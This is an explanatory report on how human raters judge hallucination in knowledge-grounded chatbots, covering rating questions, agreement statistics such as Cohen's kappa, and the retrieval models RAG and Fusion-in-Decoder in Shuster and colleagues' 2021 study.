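# Hallucination in knowledge-grounded dialogue: how human raters judge it and whether retrieval reduces it

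## What knowledge-grounded chatbots do and what raters are asked

In knowledge-grounded dialogue, a speaker, human or machine, has to draw on documents that are either supplied in advance or found by searching during the conversation. For example, a chatbot might look up an encyclopedia article before answering a question about armadillos. Without documents, a chatbot will often state false things fluently. Researchers call this hallucination, though they do not all define the word the same way, and they have spent several years trying to find out whether documents make it rarer.

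Most of the evidence comes from people who judge a chatbot's replies after reading them or chatting with it. Software can score a reply by counting the words it shares with a human-written one, but almost any message has many good replies with few words in common. After a 2021 workshop funded by the US National Science Foundation, Mehri, Choi and colleagues (2022) still considered human judgment far more accurate than any automatic score in *Report from the NSF Future Directions Workshop on Automatic Evaluation of Dialog*. They also noted that raters differ from one another and that the same rater may score differently in a different mood. A hallucination rate in this field therefore depends on who the raters were and what material they had in front of them.

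### Wizards and apprentices

Many of the studies take their conversations from one dataset, *Wizard of Wikipedia* (Dinan, Roller and colleagues, 2018). Each conversation is between two crowdworkers (people who do small paid tasks online), one in the role of apprentice and the other in the role of wizard. The apprentice was a curious learner who chatted freely. The wizard had to inform the apprentice about the topic, and could read Wikipedia passages that the apprentice could not see. The 1,365 topics included commuting, Gouda cheese and Arnold Schwarzenegger.

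Before each of the wizard's messages, a search program compared the latest two messages with Wikipedia and displayed the opening paragraphs of the best-matching articles, along with the first ten sentences of the article on the topic itself. The wizard had about 61 sentences to choose from. The wizard clicked the one most relevant to the planned reply, or a button marked "no sentence used" (6.2% of the time), and then typed the reply. In one conversation, the apprentice claimed to be a lifeguard. The wizard clicked a sentence about lifeguard services that also carry out mountain rescues, and replied with that fact in more conversational words. Later researchers call the clicked sentence the gold knowledge. The collection holds 22,311 conversations of about nine messages each, and the researchers kept 58 topics out of the training portion to test models on unfamiliar subjects.

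The instructions told wizards not to parrot Wikipedia and to make the knowledge fun if they could, which left them free to add things that the clicked sentence did not contain. *On the Origin of Hallucinations in Conversational Models* (Dziri, Milton and colleagues, 2022) reports that two linguists later checked 200 of the human-written replies against the source passage and judged 62% wholly or partly unsupported, counting personal opinions as unsupported.

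### Replying with and without documents

The dataset was meant to train a model that could take the wizard's place. A language model writes its reply a word or part of a word at a time, at each step computing what is likely to come next given the conversation so far. It computes this from its weights, often billions of numbers that training has adjusted until the model predicts its training text well. The weights contain no list of facts to look up, so whatever the model can state about the footballer Thierry Henry exists only as a tendency for some words to follow others. Komeili, Shuster and Weston (2021), in *Internet-Augmented Dialogue Generation*, liken this to lossy compression, which can shrink a photograph by discarding detail. The weights also stay fixed after training, so they contain nothing about last night's match.

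Chatbots easily get names and dates wrong. Shuster, Poff and colleagues (2021), in *Retrieval Augmentation Reduces Hallucination in Conversation*, noted that models mix up facts about two similar people or things, or get a single word wrong in an otherwise correct sentence. In one example, a model without documents told a fan of Henry that the player was born in 1931 and had played for England's youth teams. Versions of the model that could retrieve text from Wikipedia gave his birth year as 1977, and one correctly called him French.

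In retrieval, the system fetches documents before the model writes its reply. It either uses the conversation's messages as the query or has a model write search terms based on them. It then scores the documents in its collection against the query and adds the text of the best few to the conversation in the model's input. The model still writes from its weights, but the text it is continuing may now include the correct year of birth.

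The chatbot can still reply without using that year. Komeili and colleagues report several failures in their own system, which uses live web search. In one case, its query about a venue left out the venue's name. In another, it mixed up the evidence it had found and credited Bruno Mars with work on a Cardi B song, though the two did collaborate on other songs. Sometimes it had the right document but still produced a bland, generic reply. Retrieval makes a correct reply easier to produce, but how much easier has to be measured.

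### The 2018 test

Dinan and colleagues made an early attempt to measure what knowledge adds, but they did not measure whether the model's statements were true. Crowdworkers chatted with a model for three to five turns about a topic they had picked from a short list, then scored how much they "liked" the conversation from 1 to 5, which the researchers called engagingness. They collected 546 rated conversations from 464 workers, including 100 conversations between two humans for comparison.

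The researchers tested four models. Two chose each reply from a stock of human-written messages, and two composed their own. The paper calls the first kind "retrieval models", using "retrieval" to mean choosing a reply rather than fetching documents. One model of each kind was given Wikipedia sentences to work from. As a rough measure of how much knowledge each partner showed, the researchers also scored the overlap between that partner's words and the opening of the topic's Wikipedia article, on a scale from 0 to 100.

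| Conversation partner | Liking, familiar topics | Liking, new topics | Overlap, familiar topics | Overlap, new topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 4.13 | 4.34 | 11.1 | 10.6 |
| Chooses replies, no documents | 3.33 | 3.12 | 19.8 | 13.7 |
| Chooses replies, with documents | 3.43 | 3.14 | 23.4 | 16.3 |
| Composes replies, no documents | 2.11 | 2.54 | 15.3 | 10.1 |
| Composes replies, with documents | 2.92 | 2.93 | 30.0 | 26.2 |

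People liked the composing model clearly more when it had documents, by 0.81 points on familiar topics and 0.39 on new ones. For the model that chose ready-made replies, the differences were tiny and not statistically significant. The composing model's gain may not have come from knowledge itself. Without documents, the model tended to repeat itself (one reply listed the ingredients of cookies as "flour, oil, oil, and oil"), and having Wikipedia text to copy from prevented much of this. Human partners used very little of Wikipedia's wording but were the best liked by a wide margin, so people's enjoyment of a conversation evidently does not rise in proportion to its encyclopedic content.

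Raters were not asked whether the chatbots' statements were true. The researchers read 20 conversations from each setting and found that the model that composed its replies using documents was generally accurate but sometimes got a date, name or word wrong. They reported no counts, so we can't calculate a hallucination rate. The liking score can't provide one either, because a rater who believes an error has no reason to mark the conversation down for it. In one published conversation, the model said that Granny Smith apples had grown in Asia and Europe for thousands of years, which is true of apples in general but not of that variety. Its partner was impressed and remarked that they had "been around way longer than I thought".

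### Four questions about one reply

Shuster and colleagues asked raters four questions about a reply. For consistency, raters judged whether the reply made sense, both in itself and in its conversation. For engagingness, they judged whether it engaged them and made them want to continue. For knowledgeability, they judged whether it contained *some* correct information, and for hallucination, whether *some* of it was factually incorrect, or "an admixture of ideas". Raters could answer "unclear" to either of the last two questions if they could not decide. Komeili and colleagues later had crowdworkers tick boxes for the same four qualities after each message from the model.

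Because of the word "some", a reply can be both knowledgeable and hallucinated. Suppose a person writes that they have just bought a wheel of Gouda and asks where it comes from. The chatbot replies that Gouda is Dutch, is named after a city in the Netherlands and contains no fat, and then offers an idea for supper. This reply makes sense, keeps the conversation moving and contains correct information, but the claim about fat is false, so it scores well on three qualities and badly on hallucination. A reply of only "The Netherlands" would be knowledgeable and free of hallucination, but rather dull. A reply that just congratulated the buyer and asked whether the cheese was young or old would avoid hallucination by supplying no information. A low hallucination rate therefore means little unless we also know how often the same replies were knowledgeable.

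Other researchers use the same words differently. In *Towards Unified Dialogue System Evaluation*, Finch and Choi (2020) reviewed 20 recent papers and found 21 qualities under different names, 11 of which appeared in a single paper. In one of those papers, "consistency" meant that a reply was fluent and grammatical, whereas Finch and Choi propose using it to mean that a reply does not contradict what is already known about the system. Dinan and colleagues measured engagingness as a score out of five for a whole conversation, while Shuster and colleagues measured it as a judgment of a single reply.

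Rating procedures vary too. In 16 of the 20 papers, raters read excerpts in which only the final message came from the model, and in only two did they chat with it. Raters who chat with a model can notice it contradicting something it wrote five messages earlier, which readers of excerpts can hardly do, but they have to keep up their own side of the conversation while judging. Mehri and colleagues reviewed evidence that the phrasing of a question can also change how well a study detects differences between systems.

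### False claims and unsupported claims

The hallucination question above is about whether a reply is true. Many other studies have raters judge whether a given document supports the reply. A claim is unsupported if the document does not back it up, even if the claim is true. Four more invented replies about Gouda cover the combinations of true or false and supported or unsupported.

| Reply | What the chatbot's document contains | False? | Unsupported? |
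|---|---|---|---|
| Gouda takes its name from a Dutch city. | Gouda is a Dutch cheese that takes its name from the city of Gouda. | No | No |
| Gouda usually comes from cow's milk. | The same sentence about the Dutch city | No | Yes |
| Gouda comes from Belgium. | A web page that wrongly places the origin of Gouda in Belgium | Yes | No |
| Gouda contains no fat. | The same sentence about the Dutch city | Yes | Yes |

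A rater looking for false claims flags the replies about Belgium and about fat. A rater looking for unsupported claims flags the replies about cow's milk and about fat. Both would report a hallucination rate of 50%, but they would agree on only two of the four replies, about as many as expected by chance.

The rater judging support needs only the document, while the rater judging truth must know the subject or have time to look it up. The reply about Belgium also shows a limit of retrieval, since a chatbot that faithfully copies an inaccurate web page will pass every check of support while misinforming its user.

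Recent papers tend to distinguish factuality from faithfulness. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) defines *factuality* hallucinations as those that contradict real-world facts and *faithfulness* hallucinations as those that diverge from the prompt or the supplied context. These categories correspond roughly to false and unsupported, but papers define the boundary differently. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) includes claims that no real-world evidence can verify under factuality, along with claims that are plainly wrong. *HalluScore* (2026), a question-answering benchmark, counts a reply that misreads the question as a faithfulness hallucination, even when no retrieved document is involved.

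Personal remarks are hard to classify. In the 2018 test, one model told its partner that it owned a Kindle but preferred the feel of a real book. Dziri and colleagues count opinions, feelings and experiences as hallucinations whenever the source passage does not contain them, so by their rule the Kindle claim is clearly a hallucination. A rater asked whether the reply is factually incorrect might also flag the claim, because a program owns nothing, or might let it pass as small talk. The preference for paper is even harder to judge because it makes no factual claim. Such remarks are common in conversation, so a study's rule for them can change its hallucination rate substantially, regardless of how accurate the model's factual claims are.

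### Agreement beyond chance

If raters disagree when given the same question and evidence, the rate they produce depends on who the raters are. Studies therefore have several people rate the same replies and report how closely their answers match. Mehri and colleagues note that trained experts usually agree with each other more than crowdworkers do, but are harder to recruit.

The plain percentage of matching answers is misleading, because some matches come about by luck. Two raters who answer at random will agree on half the items if there are two possible answers, and on a third if there are three. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It takes the observed agreement A<sub>o</sub> and the agreement A<sub>e</sub> to be expected by chance, and gives the share of the possible agreement beyond chance that the raters achieved:

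κ = (A<sub>o</sub> − A<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − A<sub>e</sub>)

The following example takes its figures from *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* (Artstein and Poesio, 2008), where raters sort messages into statements and requests, but the calculation is the same for hallucinated and clean replies. Two raters judge 100 replies. One calls 30 of them hallucinated and the other 40. They agree that 20 are hallucinated and that 50 are clean, so observed agreement is 0.70. If each had assigned the same number of each label at random, both would say "hallucinated" with probability 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 and both would say "clean" with probability 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42, so chance agreement is 0.54. Kappa is (0.70 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54), or about 0.35, which means that the raters' agreement covers only about a third of the distance from chance to perfect agreement. By the same formula, kappa is exactly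 0 for the two raters of the Gouda replies.

Rare labels cause another problem. In *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables*, Shankar and Bangdiwala (2014) describe cases that each have two raters agreeing on 90 of 100 items. The cases are presented here with "clean" as the common label and "hallucinated" as the rarer one.

| Both say clean | Only one says hallucinated | Both say hallucinated | Agreement expected by chance | Kappa |
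|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 10 | 20 | 0.62 | 0.74 |
| 85 | 10 | 5 | 0.82 | 0.44 |
| 90 | 10 | 0 | 0.905 | −0.05 |

When nearly everything is clean, two raters who almost always answer "clean" will almost always agree, even if they don't read the responses. Chance agreement is then close to 1, which leaves very little room for the agreement beyond chance that kappa measures. In the bottom row, chance agreement is 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.905, slightly higher than the raters' actual agreement.

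Kappa can be near zero even when raters usually agree. In *High Agreement and High Prevalence* (Zec, Soriani and colleagues, 2017), three raters classified 57 medical trials by whether the trial randomized individuals or whole communities. Nearly all the trials randomized individuals. The raters agreed 84% of the time, but kappa was 0.04. Zec and colleagues regard that as a defect of kappa and recommend Gwet's AC1 instead, which was 0.88 on the same ratings.

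AC1 is a doubtful remedy for hallucination ratings. In the bottom row of the table, AC1 is 0.89 even though the two raters never flagged the same reply. Each flagged five replies and would report a hallucination rate of 5%. If a study aims to find hallucinations, kappa describes that row better. Reporting the counts themselves is better than reporting either coefficient. A study that doesn't report the counts can report agreement separately for flagged and clean replies, an older proposal that Shankar and Bangdiwala recount.

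Kappa in its original form handles two raters and unordered labels. Fleiss's kappa handles more than two raters. Krippendorff's alpha works with any number of raters, and also with missing ratings and ordered scales. *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) defines alpha as 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, so 1 again means perfect agreement and 0 means chance. On an ordered scale, such as a Likert scale from 1 to 5, alpha can treat a 2 against a 3 as a smaller disagreement than a 1 against a 5. In one of Krippendorff's examples, four raters assign the values 1 to 5 to a dozen items. For the same ratings, alpha is 0.74 if the values are treated as names, 0.82 if they are treated as ranks and 0.85 if they are treated as evenly spaced quantities. Rare labels are a problem for alpha too, and it is also −0.05 on the bottom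 row of the table above.

A high agreement coefficient shows only that raters are applying a question in the same way. Artstein and Poesio point out that observers can share a prejudice and be wrong together. If two raters both believed that Granny Smith apples were thousands of years old, they would agree perfectly and both mark that reply as true.

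## The 2021 study in which retrieval cut rated hallucination

Shuster and colleagues compared chatbots that could retrieve Wikipedia text with one that could not. Researchers from the team's own laboratory rated 100 replies per system, all on topics absent from the models' training conversations. They judged that 68.2% of replies from the model without retrieval contained something false, against 7.9% for FiD-RAG, one of the retrieving models. With 100 replies per system, chance can't explain a gap that large. Its exact size is less certain, because raters could see a source document for the retrieving models' replies but not for the others, and because the paper doesn't report how well the raters agreed.

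The conversations came from *Wizard of Wikipedia*, and BART-Large wrote the replies both with and without retrieval. This language model has about 400 million weights, which is very small by current standards. The version without retrieval had learned to imitate the wizards' replies without seeing the passages the wizards had read. The retrieving versions added a search step and a method of drawing on several documents at once. Some of these methods make it easier than others for the model to mix up two documents.

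### Finding the documents

The search step comes from *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering* (Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues, 2020). Older search programs match words, so when a question asks about the "bad guy" in *The Lord of the Rings*, they can miss a passage that calls Sauron a "villain". The dense retriever instead compares vectors, which here are lists of 768 numbers. One neural network, the passage encoder, converts each passage into a vector, and a second, the query encoder, converts the query. A passage's score is the dot product of the two vectors, calculated by multiplying the numbers in matching positions and adding the results. In training, each question is paired with one passage that answers it and several that don't, and both networks are adjusted until the right passages score highest. "Bad guy" and "villain" then tend to produce similar vectors.

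Because the two encoders work separately, the system can do the slow step, encoding the passages, in advance. Karpukhin and colleagues cut English Wikipedia into 21,015,324 passages of 100 words and encoded each once. When a query arrives, the system encodes only the query and looks up the passages with the highest scores.

The retriever often fails to find the answer. On questions typed into Google, at least one of its top five passages contained the answer 65.2% of the time, compared with 42.9% for a standard word-matching program. Conversations are probably harder to search with than typed questions. A fan of Thierry Henry might write "he was so fast" three messages after last using his name. The query therefore has to include earlier messages, which may be about something else. Shuster and colleagues also built variants that searched separately for each turn of the conversation.

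### Combining documents by probability

Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, joined this retriever to BART-Large and called the result RAG. Their system first converts the retriever's scores into weights that add up to 1. If x is the conversation so far and z is a document, the weight of z is

p<sub>η</sub>(z | x) ∝ exp(d(z) · q(x))

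Here d(z) is the document's vector, q(x) is the conversation's vector, the dot between them is the dot product, η stands for the retriever's adjustable numbers, and ∝ means "is proportional to". The exponential function, exp, turns modest gaps between scores into large gaps between weights. With two documents, a score gap of 0.4 gives weights of about 0.6 and 0.4, and a gap of 3 gives weights of about 0.95 and 0.05.

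The system then has to compute how probable a reply is, given several documents. RAG-Sequence assumes that the whole reply comes from a single document, though it doesn't know which one:

p<sub>RAG-Sequence</sub>(y | x) ≈ Σ<sub>z</sub> p<sub>η</sub>(z | x) Π<sub>i</sub> p<sub>θ</sub>(y<sub>i</sub> | x, z, y<sub>1:i−1</sub>)

The complete reply is y, its i-th token (a word or part of a word) is y<sub>i</sub>, and y<sub>1:i−1</sub> is everything before that token. The term p<sub>θ</sub>(y<sub>i</sub> | x, z, y<sub>1:i−1</sub>) is the probability that the language model, with weights θ, gives to the next token when its input contains the conversation x, document z and the reply so far. The product Π<sub>i</sub> multiplies these probabilities over all N tokens, which gives the probability of the whole reply based on document z alone. The sum Σ<sub>z</sub> adds the results for the k highest-scoring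 documents, each multiplied by that document's weight. The formula is an approximation because it ignores every document outside the top k.

RAG-Token uses the same quantities but does the sum before the product:

p<sub>RAG-Token</sub>(y | x) ≈ Π<sub>i</sub> Σ<sub>z</sub> p<sub>η</sub>(z | x) p<sub>θ</sub>(y<sub>i</sub> | x, z, y<sub>1:i−1</sub>)

It averages over the documents afresh at each token, so one word can come mainly from one document and the next word from another.

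To illustrate the difference, suppose someone asks about Henry, and the retriever returns a passage about him with weight 0.6 and a passage about an English player born in 1966 with weight 0.4. The reply has to state a nationality and a birth year. Given either passage, the language model assigns probability 0.9 to each of these facts as stated in that passage and 0.1 to the version in the other passage.

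| Reply | RAG-Sequence | RAG-Token |
|---|---|---|
| French, born in 1977 | 0.49 | 0.34 |
| English, born in 1966 | 0.33 | 0.18 |
| French, born in 1966 | 0.09 | 0.24 |
| English, born in 1977 | 0.09 | 0.24 |

For the correct reply, RAG-Sequence computes 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.49. RAG-Token first computes the probability of "French" as 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58, gets the same figure for "1977", and multiplies the two to get 0.34. The bottom two rows describe people who appear in neither passage. RAG-Sequence gives them a combined probability of 0.18, and RAG-Token gives them 0.49. The example exaggerates the risk, because a real model would already have "French" in its input when it generated the year, which would usually make 1977 more likely. Even so, averaging at every token makes it easier for the model to blend two people into one.

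Blending can also be useful. When Lewis and colleagues had RAG-Token write a quiz clue about Ernest Hemingway, it drew on one document for *The Sun Also Rises* and another for *A Farewell to Arms*. The document weights mattered most at the start of each title and then evened out, and the researchers concluded that BART could complete the titles from its own parameters. They also had people compare 452 pairs of quiz clues, one from RAG-Token and one from BART without documents. People rated RAG-Token's clue more factual in 42.7% of the pairs and BART's in 7.1%. So there was already some human evidence for retrieval in 2020, though for single sentences rather than conversation.

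RAG also trains the retriever. Training raises the probability of the human-written reply under the formulas above, and it can do this by giving more weight to documents that make that reply more likely. Nobody has to label the right document. Training updates the query encoder but leaves the passage encoder fixed, which avoids encoding millions of passages again. In Shuster and colleagues' models, the query encoder had first been trained on questions, so this further training could adapt it to conversations.

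### Fusion-in-Decoder

Izacard and Grave (2020), in *Leveraging Passage Retrieval with Generative Models for Open Domain Question Answering*, combined documents inside the language model rather than by averaging probabilities. BART-Large has two parts, an encoder that converts the input text into vectors and a decoder that writes the output while consulting those vectors. Fusion-in-Decoder attaches the question to each passage separately, runs each pair through the encoder, and joins all the resulting vectors end to end for the decoder. *Context Quality Matters in Training Fusion-in-Decoder for Extractive Open-Domain Question Answering* (2024) writes this as

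a = D([E(p̃<sub>1</sub>); …; E(p̃<sub>n</sub>)])

where a is the answer, p̃<sub>1</sub> to p̃<sub>n</sub> are the n passages with the question attached, E is the encoder, D is the decoder, and the semicolons mean that the vectors are joined. In a chatbot, the conversation takes the place of the question. Since the encoder handles one passage at a time, doubling the number of passages only doubles its work. Encoding them as one long text would roughly quadruple the work of comparing every word with every other.

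The retriever's weights don't appear in this formula. *Context Quality Matters in Training Fusion-in-Decoder for Extractive Open-Domain Question Answering* points out that the order of the passages doesn't affect the result either. The decoder therefore receives the passage ranked 25th in the same way as the one ranked first, and it has to select which to use.

The original Fusion-in-Decoder also left the retriever untrained. Shuster and colleagues therefore trained RAG-Token on the conversations first, then moved its query encoder into Fusion-in-Decoder, a combination they called FiD-RAG. Results on their project page suggest that this helped a lot. Perplexity, a score that falls as a model gives higher probability to the human-written replies, was 14.34 with the ordinary retriever and 11.59 with the one from RAG-Token.

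RAG-Token had a perplexity of 11.75, almost the same as FiD-RAG's. But when the models used five retrieved documents, raters flagged 17.0% of RAG-Token's replies as hallucinated and 7.9% of FiD-RAG's. If that gap is real, comparing the models' perplexities would have missed it.

### What the raters saw

For each chatbot reply, raters saw the conversation so far, the reply the human wizard had written, and the gold knowledge (the sentence the wizard had clicked). If the chatbot used retrieval, they also saw the retrieved document that shared the most words with its reply.

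This is much better evidence than the crowdworkers in the 2018 test had. A researcher who can read a passage about Thierry Henry while judging a reply about him should notice if the reply says he was born in 1931. Later studies asked crowdworkers similar questions about live chats without giving them any source, so the rates from those studies are not directly comparable with the ones here.

But raters had less evidence for checking BART-Large's replies than for checking those of the retrieval models. Suppose the gold knowledge concerns Henry's years at Arsenal, and two chatbots both reply that he was born in 1977. One took the year from a retrieved passage, which the rater can read. BART-Large took it from its weights, so the rater can check it only against personal knowledge or a search. The rater might mark the claim as correct, unclear or hallucinated, even though it is true in both replies.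 This would tend to inflate BART-Large's hallucination rate relative to the others. Raters were asked about false claims, but the materials made it easiest to judge whether a document supported the reply.

The extra document also let raters tell which kind of chatbot had written the reply, because a reply shown without a retrieved document could only have come from a model without retrieval. The paper doesn't report that the raters were kept unaware of which system they were judging, and hiding the systems' names would not have been enough. The raters worked in the laboratory that had built the systems, and may well have expected retrieval to help.

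### Ambiguities in the questions

The raters answered these questions, paraphrased here except for the words in quotation marks:

| Quality | Question |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Is the reply sensible, both as part of the conversation and when read alone? |
| Engagingness | Does the reply hold your interest, and would you like to keep chatting? |
| Knowledgeability | Is there "some" accurate information in the reply? |
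| Hallucination | Is "some" of what the chatbot wrote false, or "an admixture of ideas"? |

Three of the four combine two questions. A reply can be sensible by itself but irrelevant to the conversation, and a rater can be interested in a reply without wanting to keep chatting. A single yes or no doesn't show which question the rater was answering.

The word "some" makes the hallucination question strict, since one wrong word is enough. BART-Large's reply to the Henry fan got both Henry's birth year and his country wrong, but a rater can flag the reply only once, so it counts the same as a reply whose only error is a birth year of 1978. The percentages measure how many replies contained an error, but not the number or seriousness of the errors.

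Long replies are also at a disadvantage. If each factual claim independently has a 5% chance of being wrong, a reply with four claims has about a 19% chance of containing at least one error.

"An admixture of ideas" is harder to interpret. It probably refers to the kind of error in the invented example above, where the facts belong to two different people. Such a reply is already factually incorrect, so the phrase would add nothing. But a rater could also apply it to a reply that correctly describes Henry's birth and then gives correct facts about another player, even though nothing in that reply is false. Raters who read the phrase broadly would flag more replies than raters who read it as an example of factual error, especially for systems that draw on many documents.

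The word "some" makes the knowledgeability question lenient, because one correct fact is enough. It is unclear how trivial that fact can be. BART-Large's reply correctly treated Henry as a footballer, but the fan already knew that. Both strict and lenient raters would call the reply hallucinated, but only lenient ones would also call it knowledgeable. The versions with retrieval that gave his birth year as 1977 don't raise this problem, since the year is correct and the fan had not mentioned it.

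The "unclear" option let raters avoid guessing, but the paper doesn't explain how it counted those answers in the percentages. Suppose raters mark 8 of 100 replies as hallucinated, 82 as not hallucinated and 10 as unclear. The hallucination rate is 8% if "unclear" counts as not hallucinated, 8.9% if the researchers drop those replies, and 18% if it counts as hallucinated. This choice could easily erase a 10-point gap in hallucination rates, though not a 60-point gap.

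### How large the effect was

The table compares BART-Large without documents and FiD-RAG with five documents. The ranges in brackets are approximate 95% intervals calculated for this report, assuming 100 independent yes-or-no judgments per system.

| Judgment | BART-Large, no retrieval | FiD-RAG, 5 documents | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated | 68.2% (59 to 77) | 7.9% (4 to 15) | −60.3 (−71 to −50) |
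| Knowledgeable | 34.1% (26 to 44) | 96.1% (90 to 98) | +62.0 (+52 to +72) |
| Engaging | 85.5% (77 to 91) | 78.0% (69 to 85) | −7.5 (−18 to +3) |

The differences in hallucination and knowledgeability are many times larger than sampling error. Nearly all of FiD-RAG's replies contained correct information, so it didn't achieve its low hallucination rate by avoiding facts. Its hallucination and knowledgeability percentages add up to 104%. If both refer to the same set of replies, at least 4% of the replies were both knowledgeable and hallucinated, which is about half of those in which raters found an error. FiD-RAG's typical failure was apparently a partly correct reply, which may be harder for a user to catch than a wholly wrong one.

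The intervals are rough. One hundred single yes-or-no answers can't produce a figure like 68.2%, so some replies must have been rated more than once, or some answers must have been missing. Extra ratings would not narrow the intervals much, because there would still be only 100 different replies. The dataset has only 58 unfamiliar topics, so some replies must have shared a topic, and a model that gets a topic wrong once may do so again. That would make the true intervals somewhat wider. But if all the systems replied to the same 100 conversations, comparing them conversation by conversation could be more precise than the comparison above.

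The paper doesn't report how often the raters agreed, so we also can't tell how much the rates depended on who the raters were. Raters who seldom flag anything can still disagree about which replies to flag. This is a concern for FiD-RAG, where they flagged only about 8 in 100 replies, but less of a concern for BART-Large, where they flagged about two-thirds.

Retrieval would show a large effect even if the raters were severely biased in its favor. Suppose that a third of the hallucinations they marked against BART-Large were true statements that they couldn't verify, and that they missed half of FiD-RAG's errors because the replies sounded like the document beside them. The corrected rates would be about 45% for BART-Large and 16% for FiD-RAG, still a reduction of nearly two-thirds.

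A more serious limit is that the 68.2% rate comes from BART-Large, a small model whose training encouraged it to state facts it had no means of checking. It was also tested on topics that its training conversations had not covered. The wizards in those conversations wrote with Wikipedia open, and their replies are full of names, dates and places. A model that learns from the replies without seeing the passages learns to produce similar details whether or not its weights contain them. The reply about Henry, for example, reads like an encyclopedia entry, but its contents are wrong. Larger models store more facts in their weights, and their developers can train them to reply that they don't know, so retrieval would probably remove a smaller share of their errors. The raters also judged only one reply at a time, and a later test measured how this study's model performs over several turns.

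### Why more documents made things worse

Raters found more hallucination with 25 retrieved documents than with five, even though the larger set is more likely to include the right passage.

| System | 5 documents | 25 documents | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAG-Token | 17.0% (11 to 26) | 21.5% (15 to 31) | +4.5 (−6 to +15) |
| FiD-RAG | 7.9% (4 to 15) | 19.8% (13 to 29) | +11.9 (+2 to +21) |

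RAG-Token's increase is well within sampling error. FiD-RAG's rate more than doubled, and the interval for the change narrowly excludes zero. If the true rates were equal, the chance of seeing a difference this large would be about 1 in 70 by a standard test. This section makes six comparisons, and the result would not be significant after the usual correction for that number. The evidence for FiD-RAG's 9.1-point advantage over RAG-Token with five documents is weaker still, because the interval reaches almost exactly to zero. The ratings firmly establish only that both systems hallucinated far less than BART-Large. They give moderate evidence that FiD-RAG hallucinates more with extra documents.

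Shuster and colleagues also found that Knowledge F1 fell as the number of documents rose. This score measures how many words a reply shares with the gold knowledge. It combines precision, the share of the reply's words that occur in the gold sentence, with recall, the share of the gold sentence's words that occur in the reply:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The result is multiplied by 100. If the gold sentence is "Thierry Henry was born in 1977" and a chatbot replies "Thierry Henry was born in 1931", five of the six words match in each direction. Precision and recall are both 5/6, so Knowledge F1 is 83, although the only informative word is wrong. The reply "He won the World Cup with France" is true but scores 0.

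A fall in Knowledge F1 doesn't show that a chatbot has become less accurate, because a chatbot with 25 documents has more facts to choose from and is less likely to pick the one that the wizard picked. Only the human ratings suggest that some of the new material was false. But Knowledge F1 also fell, and because it is computed, it doesn't depend on raters' expectations.

Extra passages had helped in question answering. When Izacard and Grave raised the number from 10 to 100, Fusion-in-Decoder's accuracy rose by 6% on one set of trivia questions and by 3.5% on questions from Google searches. The difference between the tasks may explain this. A trivia question has one short answer, and several passages may repeat it, so each extra passage is another chance to find it. A remark about Henry has no single right reply, so the chatbot may use any fact in any of the 25 passages, and the lower-ranked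 ones are more likely to concern somebody else. Fusion-in-Decoder gets no signal that these passages scored poorly, whereas RAG-Token gives them little weight. That would fit the larger rise for FiD-RAG, although the study has too few replies to confirm that the two systems responded differently.

Training may also have played a part. When Izacard and Grave tested models with 100 passages on the Google questions, a model trained with five passages got 37.8% right, compared with 46.5% for one trained with 100. Briefly training the weaker model further with 100 passages raised its score to 45.0%. A chatbot trained with five documents could similarly make more errors when given 25. Those extra errors would come from the mismatch between training and use, which more training could fix, rather than from the number of documents itself.

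### Whether accuracy cost engagingness

The paper's abstract describes the goal as "maximizing knowledgeability while retaining conversational ability", and the authors conclude that greater factual accuracy did not reduce conversational ability. The engagingness ratings are too imprecise to confirm this. Raters found 85.5% of BART-Large's replies engaging and 78.0% of FiD-RAG's, and the interval for the difference runs from a loss of 18 points to a gain of 3, which is compatible with no loss or with a loss that users would notice. The study would have needed about 410 replies per system to have an 80% chance of detecting a true drop of 7.5 points.

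Another of the paper's results suggests some loss of engagingness. Across the systems that raters judged, engagingness and Knowledge F1 had a correlation of −0.66, so systems whose replies stuck closer to the gold knowledge tended to be less engaging. The correlation is imprecise because there is only one data point per system, and BART-Large alone could account for much of it, since it had no documents to copy from and scored high on engagingness. But the correlation agrees in direction with the 7.5-point drop and with the 2018 test, in which human partners used very little of Wikipedia's wording and were the best liked.

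Falsehood did little to lower the engagingness ratings. Raters marked 68.2% of BART-Large's replies as hallucinated and 85.5% as engaging. If both percentages refer to the same replies, at least 53.7% were both, since the two add up to 153.7%. These raters were researchers with the gold knowledge in front of them, and they had often just marked the reply as false. They may have answered as they imagined an ordinary user would, or enjoyed the replies anyway. A developer who tuned a chatbot on engagingness ratings alone would have had no reason to add retrieval and a weak reason to leave it out.

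## Live chats rated by crowdworkers without sources

Crowdworkers who chat with a bot mark far fewer of its replies as false than the laboratory raters in the 2021 study did. In two studies that used the same method, workers marked between 3% and 9% of each bot's replies as factually incorrect, whether or not the bot could search the web. The laboratory raters found something false in 68.2% of replies from a model without retrieval and in 7.9% from one with it. The crowdworkers had no documents to check against and had to keep up their own side of the conversation, which probably explains much of the difference, although their bots also talked about different topics.

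### Conversations built on web search

Komeili and colleagues trained the bots for one of these studies on a new collection of conversations, *Wizard of the Internet*. As in *Wizard of Wikipedia*, one crowdworker plays a curious apprentice and another plays a wizard who looks things up, but here the wizard types queries into a web search engine and the apprentice plays a character with an interest, such as a tennis fan whose favorite player is Rafael Nadal. The wizard clicks any useful sentences in the results and writes a reply. To encourage talk of recent events, the system also runs each query with the word "news" added.

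The collection holds 9,633 conversations of about ten messages each. Wizards searched before 85% of their messages, and only about 9% of the searches led to Wikipedia.

The researchers then trained two bots to take the wizard's place, both based on BART-Large, the small language model from the 2021 study. One replies using only its weights. The other learned from the wizards' queries to write a search query, which it sends to Bing. It then reads the opening of five web pages and composes its reply with Fusion-in-Decoder.

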